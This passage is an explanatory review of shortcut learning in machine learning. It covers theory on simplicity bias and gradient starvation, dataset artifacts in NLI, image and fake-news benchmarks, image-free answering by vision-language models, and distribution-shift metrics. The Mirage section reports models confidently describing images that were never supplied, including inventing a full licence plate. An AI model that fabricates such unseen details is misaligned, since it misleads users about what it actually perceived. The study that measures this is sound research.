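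The statistical skew arises because typical examples, in which the spurious cue agrees with the label, outnumber the exceptions, by 19 to 1 in the small task. The typical examples quickly build up a weight on the spurious cue, and once all the margins are large, training does little to correct it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the intended cue contributes about 3.7 to the score after 1,000 steps and the spurious cue 1.5. After 100,000 steps, the intended cue contributes 8.4 and the spurious cue still 1.5, so the spurious cue's share shrinks, but very slowly. The classifier gets every training example right at both points, but after 1,000 steps it would still fail on an exception whose spurious cue was three times as strong as any in training.

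The geometric skew affects even the max-margin classifier. Finding the widest gap is equivalent to finding the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every example a margin of at least 1. Separating a large, varied set of images usually takes larger weights than separating a few. Suppose the weights on the intended features need a sum of squares of 20 to give every image a margin of 1, but only 2 to do so for the exceptions alone.

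A weight of 1 on the spurious cue gives the typical images the full margin they need and adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. It also gives the exceptions a margin of −1, so the intended features must add 2 to their margins. This requires doubling the weights used for the exceptions, which raises their sum of squares from 2 to 8. The total is 9, compared with 20 for a rule that ignores the spurious cue, provided the weights for the exceptions don't reduce the typical images' margins. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the spurious cue, even though the intended features alone could classify every image correctly.

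Nagarajan and colleagues showed the effect with handwritten digits, which they transformed so that a linear classifier could separate the low digits from the high ones. They then added one number to represent a background colour. As they raised its agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier did progressively worse on a test with the colours reversed. They also proved that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious cue in such tasks when both skews are absent. The proof does not cover deep networks, but they found effects of both skews there in experiments.

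### Why a larger network can do worse on the exceptions

A larger network can memorise more exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a network with more weights than it needs can use the spurious cue for the majority group, where the cue agrees with the label, and memorise the examples in the minority group, where it does not.

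A rough calculation for a linear model shows why this solution can need smaller weights. Suppose each image has *d* incidental details, each randomly 1 or −1, and the training set contains 100 exceptions. Weights matched to one image's details can raise its margin by 2 with a sum of squares of only 4/*d*. Memorising all 100 exceptions therefore needs a sum of squares of about 0.4 when *d* is 1,000, and 0.04 when *d* is 10,000. With ten details, the model could not fit 100 arbitrary images individually and would have to find something they share, such as the intended feature.

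The larger model can reach 100% training accuracy and still fail on new exceptions, because their incidental details do not match the ones it memorised. Exceptions may be so rare that these failures hardly affect the average score. The argument requires a strong spurious cue, few exceptions and enough training to fit them, so it does not imply that larger networks always do worse.

### A theorem about two-layer networks

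Most of the proofs above concern linear models or networks that behave much like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose layers train together, as is usual. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Each batch here contains new examples, so the results do not depend on memorisation.

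Every input is a list of *d* entries, each 1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two entries differ and negative if they are the same, a relation called XOR, for "exclusive or". Neither entry predicts the label by itself. The third entry is the spurious cue, which matches the label except in a share λ of the inputs. The remaining entries are random.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as *d* grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This happens even with enough examples, up to minor factors, for the network to learn XOR if the third entry carried no information. Early in training, the weights for XOR and for the spurious cue grow by similar percentages, but the spurious cue has a large head start. Once the spurious cue dominates, the majority group's margins become large and the XOR feature almost stops growing.

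The theorem requires small initial weights, large batches and a network whose width grows with *d*. It also requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so exceptions must become rarer as inputs get longer. The result applies at a particular point in training and does not show that the network would never learn XOR.

If the share of exceptions, λ, stays fixed, the XOR feature can eventually overtake the spurious cue. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a single neuron, the spurious weight stops growing when its margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), because the majority and minority groups then pull it equally in opposite directions. XOR is right for both groups, so they still pull its weight in the same direction. The average pull on that weight is 2λ(1 − λ), which is 0.18 with 10% exceptions, 0.02 with 1% and 0.002 with 0.1%. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.05,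 the formula implies that XOR overtakes the spurious cue after about 250 steps with 10% exceptions, 1,200 with 1% and 8,100 with 0.1%.

Their simulations with a full network are consistent with the general picture. When exceptions were common enough, several neurons learned XOR at around step 500, while others kept the spurious cue. Starvation may therefore be only a delay if the training data contains exceptions, although the delay can be longer than the training run.

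Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw a similar sequence with coloured digits, where the network learned colour quickly and the digit became dominant later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and random noise in the images increased it. Their theory predicts that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while small batches favour the intended feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, and it uses squared error instead of the logistic loss. Its prediction does not contradict the XOR theorem, which requires large batches and very rare exceptions.

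### Where a shortcut sits inside a network

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which layers cause the damage when a network learns a shortcut. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks either on clean data, in which the spurious cue was unrelated to the label, or on skewed data, in which it nearly always matched the label. The cues were a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image, the background in Waterbirds (a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water), and gender in the CelebA hair-colour task.

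The researchers divided each network into six consecutive blocks and built hybrids, training some blocks on clean data and the rest on skewed data. To measure how much the early blocks encode the spurious cue, they combined later blocks trained on skewed data with early blocks trained on clean data and recorded how far the error fell. To measure how much the early blocks lose the intended features, they trained later blocks on clean data on top of early blocks trained on skewed data and recorded how much extra error remained.

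No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mainly encode the spurious cue and deep layers mainly forget the intended features. That order held throughout, but how shallow the encoding was varied. For the digit in the corner, the second and third blocks of DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, did about 80% of the encoding, while the fourth block of VGG-11, an older convolutional network, did 72%. For gender and hair colour, the fifth block did 59% to 65% of the encoding in all four architectures.

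Forgetting was more consistent, with the last block, a single linear layer, accounting for 67% to 88% of it in every combination of network and dataset. Training only that layer on clean data removed most of the extra error, so the earlier blocks must have retained much of the information needed for the intended rule. This is why retraining only the last layer can work well. However, these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and a network trained from scratch on skewed data might never learn the same features.

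### An easy cue for one network may be hard for another

How easy a cue is to learn depends on the architecture, as the two networks trained on stars and moons showed. The same skew also harmed some of Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks much more than others. The table gives their percentage error rates on clean test images.

| Network | Corner digit: clean training | Corner digit: skewed training | Waterbirds: clean training | Waterbirds: skewed training |
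|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4 | 17.5 | 2.0 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 25.3 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| VGG-11 | 7.2 | 52.4 | 2.5 | 25.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 10.9 |

The skewed corner digits lowered VGG-11's accuracy by 45 percentage points, but lowered that of ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network, by only 10. ConvNeXt-T is the largest of the four networks, so a larger network does not necessarily rely more on a shortcut. However, the networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of size. On the hair-colour task, skewed training affected all four networks similarly, raising their error from about 6% to between 19% and 21%.

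Simplicity bias can also cause harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group than another, even when both have the same number of examples, because one group's examples are more complex for that model.

An easy cue is sometimes the right one. If it predicts the label equally well wherever people use the model, starvation helps, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker regularities that may be accidents of the training set. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why deep networks generalise at all. Suppressing the bias can therefore hurt performance. In the CelebA experiment, the penalty that doubled accuracy on blond men lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

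## Cases in which a high score came from the wrong cue

Researchers deliberately added most of the shortcuts in the experiments on gradient starvation and simplicity bias. Similar cues have entered widely used datasets by accident, because of how people wrote or collected the examples.

### Sentence pairs that one sentence gives away

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). SNLI, a dataset from Stanford, has about 550,000 such pairs. To build it, online workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict it.

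In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises, the corresponding figures were 53.9% and 35.4%. Researchers call a model that receives only part of the input a partial-input baseline.

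The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote contradictions by using "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They tended to make sentences neutral by adding a reason or purpose. Entailed sentences often contained general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and the example in the workers' instructions included a sentence about animals outdoors. No single word revealed the label of many sentences. "Sleeping" appeared in only 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many small cues.

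Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly, and "hard" examples, which it had misclassified. DIIN, a strong model of the time that read both sentences, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its overall score therefore probably overstated how well it could compare two sentences. But DIIN did not rely only on the cues that fastText had found, since it classified most of the hard examples correctly and fastText had classified none of them correctly. Some of the gap may also exist because some hard examples are difficult for other reasons.

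Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of these, SPR, it scored 86.6%, above the best previously reported result of 80.6%. SPR contains hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which is plausible whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, unlike using an accident of the dataset, but a high score from partial input could come from either.

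### A rule about shared words

A model that reads both sentences can still use a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This rule correctly accepts "The actor paid the judge" after "The judge was paid by the actor", but it also wrongly accepts the same hypothesis after "The actor was paid by the judge".

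Training on MultiNLI did little to steer a model away from the rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time when it applied. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contained a negation that was missing from the hypothesis. A model could handle those by adding a second crude rule about negation, leaving only 128 exceptions that neither rule covered.

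To test this suspicion, the researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS. The hypothesis reused words from the premise in every pair but followed from it in only half. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model. All four had done well on the ordinary test, and one of them, ESIM, had scored 74.1% on MultiNLI in experiments by Gururangan and colleagues. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the shared-word rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

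Such a lopsided result suggests that the models followed a consistent rule. Answering "entailment" every time would have scored only about a third on MultiNLI, so the models had learned more than that. BERT did follow word order in some sentences, as it was right 39% of the time when the hypothesis wrongly made one of two joint subjects act on the other, but it was right 0% of the time when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. Other research had found that the same version of BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data.

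### Copyright tags and chest X-rays

PASCAL VOC was a competition for recognising objects in photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed that a winning method often relied on an object's context instead of the object itself. For horses, the cue was a copyright tag. The organisers had collected the images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and many of the horse pictures carried this tag.

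According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), organisers and participants overlooked the watermark on the horse pictures for many years. The test images came from the same source and carried the same watermark, so a classifier that relied on it could still score well. An explanation method exposed the problem by marking the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's answer. Explaining a single test image can be enough to reveal this kind of mistake, but measuring how far accuracy would fall without the watermark would take a test on horse pictures that lack it.

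During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that their models could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent such models relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed when tested at new hospitals. They blame how researchers had assembled the training data. For example, if the positive X-rays come from some hospitals and the negative ones from others, any difference between the hospitals' machines or image processing predicts the label.

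DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result on outside data does not prove that a model relies on signs of disease, because data from another hospital may contain the same unintended cue. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with portable machines, a model that recognises portable X-rays could do well at either.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* identifies sharpness and contrast as misleading cues in COVIDx, an early public dataset of COVID-19 chest X-rays. A network could separate positive from negative cases using differences in these cues alone. The paper's test found neither cue in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, but it could not rule out cues it was not designed to detect.

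### Fake news with a giveaway label

The ISOT corpus, a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors, pairs 21,417 articles from the Reuters news agency with 23,481 from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Papers routinely report F1 scores above 0.98 on it. F1 combines precision, the share of articles labelled fake that really are fake, with recall, the share of fake articles that the model finds:

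F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that a classifier could separate real from fake news articles with an F1 of 1.000 when it was given only each article's topic label and none of its text. Every real article has the label "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and every fake one has one of six other labels, so the label always identifies the class. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who has released the code.

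Researchers can delete the topic field, as with the monthly-salary column in the earlier example of leakage. Verma found two more problems that deletion can fix. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the articles in an ordinary test split also appeared word for word in the training set. But removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a simple text classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981, and deleting the 1,000 most informative words from its vocabulary still left an F1 of 0.926. The real and fake articles differed too broadly in style for deleting a short list of words to remove the difference. Real articles had the house style of a news agency, with many uses of "said" and weekday names, while fake ones had the habits of web publishing, such as "featured image" credits.

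Verma next trained two models on some topics and tested them on others. The real articles were about US politics in training and world news in the test, and the fake articles also had different topic labels in the two sets. One model was linear and used the frequencies of words and word pairs. The other was DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same articles. On an ordinary held-out test, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.999 and the linear model had 0.991. On the new topics, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.259 and the linear model's to 0.807.

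These raw figures overstate the drop in performance, because only 12% of the articles in the new-topic test were fake, compared with 46% in the ordinary test. Precision falls when fake articles are rarer, even if a model classifies real and fake articles as accurately as before. When Verma resampled the test to restore the original proportions, the F1 was 0.943 for the linear model and 0.689 for DistilBERT.

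The table uses two measures that do not depend on the proportion of fake items. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random fake item a higher "fake" score than a random real one, so guessing at random would score 0.5. The other measure is the share of real items that the model labelled fake, calculated from the reported results.

| Test | Linear: AUC | Linear: real items labelled fake | DistilBERT: AUC | DistilBERT: real items labelled fake |
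|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT, ordinary held-out | 0.9995 | 0.6% | 1.000 | Under 0.1% |
| ISOT, new topics | 0.987 | 5.5% | 0.965 | 77% |
| LIAR | 0.562 | 62% | 0.569 | 54% |

On new topics, DistilBERT still ranked most fake articles above most real ones, but it labelled nearly everything fake. All the real articles in its training data were about US politics, so it may have learned to treat other subjects as a sign that an article was fake. The result was similar across five random seeds. Over those runs, DistilBERT's F1 on unseen articles from the training topics averaged 0.9999, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem. A split by date would not have revealed much either, since both models did nearly as well on later articles as on the ordinary test.

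The last row of the table comes from LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. All the models Verma tested on it, including a second linear one, came close to chance, and none matched the 56% accuracy that labelling every statement real would give. The models had learned almost nothing from ISOT that helped them classify LIAR's statements. Some of this failure may come from the change of format, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415. DistilBERT's larger loss on new topics is evidence about only one pretrained model with one set of training choices.

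### Questions about images that are not there

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Researchers often test such models with multiple-choice questions about pictures, which resemble a classification task with the options as labels. The partial-input baseline is then a model given the question and the options but no picture.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning that anything was missing. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the six benchmarks covered medicine, university subjects and video. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. On individual benchmarks, they kept between 60% and 99%, and generally the most on the medical ones.

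Guessing accounts for part of these percentages. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 80% with images could keep 62.5% of its score by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The table shows these counts as percentages beside the scores with images.

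| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1: without / with images | Gemini-2.5-Pro: without / with | Gemini-3-Pro: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of the part above chance. All three models still scored far above chance on MMMU-Pro, even though the benchmark's designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer.

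Gemini-3-Pro's results are less dramatic than the paper's summary, since the model kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy on these benchmarks without images. The paper also reports that every model's score without images exceeded the gain from adding them, but in its table Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The claim and the table may come from different runs. Gemini-3-Pro also did better than the older Gemini-2.5-Pro with images and worse without them, so better use of text cues is unlikely to explain its higher scores.

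Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 further questions about images that did not exist. On average, the models they tested described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to read a licence plate, for example, Gemini-3-Pro gave a full Texas plate number. A detailed description in a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it has used an image.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they did not mention the missing image. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it acts as if an image is present, but the experiment does not identify those patterns. The question and options were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the model used them. An instruction to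 guess may also make a model reason less carefully. Either way, asking a model to guess may understate how much it can answer from the text.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, without the X-rays. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. On a held-out test, the model outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

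The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on ReXVQA's labels and tested it on unseen questions from the same benchmark. The model received no images in training or testing, so its success must come from regularities in the text. It was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions beforehand.

The four leading models were trained very differently, on huge collections of text and images for many purposes, and Asadi and colleagues did not fine-tune them on the six benchmarks. Their accuracy without images could have several sources. A patient's age and symptoms often make one diagnosis more likely, and using that information is ordinary medical reasoning. The wording of the options may favour one answer. The models may also have seen some of the questions during training, since the benchmarks are public. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's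 accuracy on the two benchmarks where the researchers tested this, which suggests that it had learned something about them. These results do not show that training on a benchmark's labels taught the four models a shortcut.

The small text-only model outscored the radiologists after training on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style, while the radiologists drew on their knowledge of X-rays. The model cannot read X-rays, so its result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is possible without that skill. Fine-tuning a similar model with the X-rays included would show how much the images add.

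### When a model can answer without the image but still uses it

Removing the image shows whether the text is enough for a correct answer, but not what the model does when it has both. Suppose a patient's history makes pneumonia three times as likely as the only alternative, and an X-ray independently makes it nine times as likely. A model should answer "pneumonia" either way, with 75% confidence from the history alone and 96% from both. If the X-ray had favoured the alternative just as strongly, the combined odds would have been three to one against pneumonia, and the answer should have changed.

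A better test of whether a model uses an image is therefore to change the image and leave the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) did this with 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replacing each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7% on the altered ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images, but note that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

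The same figures are also evidence that the models used the images. The text did not change but the correct answer did, so a model that ignored the images could be right on at most one version of each question, and its two accuracies could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have changed to the new correct answer on at least 35% of the questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minimum is 28%. These models therefore used the images often but not reliably.

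Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on a larger set of questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. The researchers then selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal* set that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with images and 37.7% without, compared with 20% for random guessing.

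Much of GPT-5's accuracy without images seems to have come from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, that accuracy fell to 20.0%, which is chance. If the question itself had pointed to the right diagnosis, irrelevant alternatives should have made it easier to choose. The fall suggests that GPT-5 had been using the original combination of options, perhaps because it had seen the questions before. With images, the same change raised its accuracy to 90.9%.

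A large drop in accuracy when images are removed can come from refusals to answer rather than from skill at reading images. Refusing is the right response to a missing X-ray, but it scores the same as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, found similar behaviour when they replaced the images in 60 Italian medical questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because of refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.8% to 77.2%, GPT-5-mini from 88.0% to 79.5% and Gemini 2.0 from 83.7% to 81.3%. With only 60 questions, the 95% intervals extend roughly 7 to 11 points either side of each figure, so the order of the last three drops is unreliable.

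### Clues in the answer options

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited more questions, 7,706 from six medical image benchmarks, and included some newer models. Thirteen openly available model configurations averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. Without the image, the strong GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 versions also scored much higher with the question text and options than with the options alone. This need not be a fault in the models, since the question text includes the patient's history.

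An advantage from the answer options alone is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the options, measurements derived from them and the name of the dataset. On one benchmark, MedThinkVQA, it scored 57.8%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Like the text-only X-ray model, this classifier learned directly from labels and received no images.

The correct option in a multiple-choice question is often longer or more specific than the others. To test whether models use this cue, the researchers took 306 questions with an unusually long correct option and edited some of the wrong options to make the lengths more similar. They kept the image, the question and the correct answer the same wherever possible. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points across 17 model configurations. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 percentage points more often and the unedited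 wrong options 2.9 points less often. A general rise in difficulty would have made both kinds of error more common, so this pattern supports the length explanation. However, the edits may also have made some wrong options more plausible in other ways.

Other edits had smaller effects. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points when the researchers rewrote wrong options that contained telltale words such as "always" or "never", and by 4.8 points when they removed cases where only the correct option mentioned a location or direction. Erasing arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 3.6 points. These marks are not necessarily shortcuts, because a question may ask about the structure an arrow points to.

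Wang and colleagues selected and repaired 1,000 questions to make them harder to answer without the image. Accuracy without images fell to 5.2% on this set, well below what random guessing would score. The selection had evidently removed questions that models got right by luck as well as those with real clues, so the low figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the set. With the full question, including the image, accuracy was only 26.6%. In a separate review of 70 errors, the most common problem, found in 29 cases, was a fault in the question or its data. A low score on the filtered questions therefore reflects more than how well a model reads medical images.

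## How far accuracy falls on new data

Accuracy can fall on new data for many reasons, and a drop is hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the two tests. Researchers mainly measure the drop by building a new test set with the same method as the original, by building one that deliberately changes the conditions, or by finding the group within a single test set on which the model is least accurate.

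### A new test set from the old recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the original test images. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to pick, from grids of 48 images, those that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The researchers then chose ten new images for each of the 1,000 classes, aiming to match the selection frequencies of the original images.

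This design keeps the labels, the source and the selection procedure as close to the original as possible, so the drop shows how much accuracy depends on details of data collection that few users would regard as a change. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model going from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a similar remake of CIFAR-10, models lost between 3 and 15 points.

Sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one point either way, too little to explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues think a difference between the two sets of images is a more likely cause than researchers' years of tuning models against the original test images. If some of the reported progress had been specific to those images, later models should have gained less on new images than on old ones. Instead, each extra point on the original ImageNet test went with about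 1.1 extra points on ImageNetV2, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But Recht and colleagues could not exclude a loss from tuning that affects all models equally.

### A test set with changed conditions

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, deliberately varies the setting and position of familiar objects. A drop in accuracy on it measures the combined effect of these changes but does not show which of them caused it.

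The 50 ResNets in the experiment on random seeds scored 50 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from comparing different classes, because ObjectNet shares only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares ObjectNet scores with scores on ImageNet images from the same classes. It also cites a critic who found possible errors in ObjectNet's labels, though a substantial drop remained after he allowed for them.

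### The worst-off group

Worst-group accuracy can be measured on the same test set as average accuracy, by computing accuracy separately for each group and taking the lowest. Suppose a model is right on 96% of a majority group that makes up 95% of the test set, and on 40% of the minority group that makes up the rest. Its average accuracy is 93.2%, and its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

Worst-group accuracy depends on someone having labelled the right groups, and small groups can easily distort it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, and the test has 100 examples of each. The lowest of the four measured scores will average about 76%, because scores vary by chance and the measure takes the lowest.

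Choosing between models using very few examples can instead make accuracy look too high. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each minority group had only two examples, and the scores used to choose a model were much higher than its later test scores. A model that is right 60% of the time has a 36% chance of getting both examples right, so about seven of twenty such models would get a perfect score on them.

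### Where newer models stand

The ImageNetV2 drops were measured on models from 2019 and earlier, and they are a poor guide to models trained on much of the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined standard benchmarks that test a model on a new style or source of image, and found that the supposedly different sources were not well separated. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, scores highly on these benchmarks without further training. The paper suggests that the benchmarks are too easy for such models, possibly because the training data already contained similar images or the test images themselves. A small drop may therefore mean only that the model had already seen such data in training.

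Accuracy can still fall sharply on less familiar data, as it did for GPT-5 on medical questions with swapped images and for the 2026 system for grading diabetic eye disease when tested on an outside dataset.

Recent worst-group results vary widely. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for standard training on two sets of hospital records. On intensive-care records, with groups defined by race and gender, average accuracy was 80.0% and worst-group accuracy was 72.1%. On a registry of heart patients, the figures were 95.1% and 93.3%. The gap can be much wider when a dataset contains a strong spurious cue. On Waterbirds, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for standard training.

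### The accuracy line

Accuracy fell sharply on ImageNetV2, but a model's ImageNet score almost determined its ImageNetV2 score. Taori and colleagues plotted the two scores for 204 ImageNet models and fitted a line to the 78 that had no special training for robustness. The line accounted for practically all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar lines in *Accuracy on the Line*, a study of more than 3,000 models. The fit was very close for a remake of CIFAR-10 (0.997) and for satellite images from later years (0.984). It was looser for wildlife cameras in new places, at 0.88 for pretrained networks and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch. On several of these tests, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Training longer, or on more images of the same kind,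 moved a model along the line but not off it.

The points lie closest to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model to explain this, in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the originals, every classifier's transformed score falls by the same constant.

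A constant of 0.35, chosen here to fit the published scores, comes close to the measured results over a wide range:

| Model | Original ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2, measured (%) | ImageNetV2, from a constant shift of 0.35 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.6 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 61.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
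| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 72.6 |

Recht and colleagues stress that their model is an illustration and not the true explanation. Anything that lowers all classifiers' accuracy about equally, including a shortcut they all share, would give the same pattern.

Still, the line is good evidence against dismissing benchmarks. The leading models on the original ImageNet test kept their lead on new images, which they should not have done if years of competition had mostly rewarded quirks of the original images. This is consistent with the finding that held-out scores hardly predict which of 50 networks with different seeds will do best on other data. Those networks differed by only about half a point on the ordinary test, while the models in the table span nearly 50 points.

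### Effective robustness

Because better models usually do better everywhere, a high score on new data is not enough to show that a method makes models more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model lies above the line, and call this its effective robustness:

ρ(*f*) = acc_new(*f*) − β(acc_old(*f*))

Here acc_old and acc_new are the accuracies of model *f* on the original and new tests, and β gives the accuracy that baseline models with the same acc_old would typically reach on the new test.

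Suppose, using invented numbers, that the baseline is β(x) = 1.1x − 20, in percentage points. Model A scores 80 on the old test and 70 on the new one. The baseline for a score of 80 is 1.1 × 80 − 20 = 68, so A has an effective robustness of +2. Model B scores 85 and 73. Its baseline is 73.5, so its effective robustness is −0.5, even though it scores higher than A on both tests.

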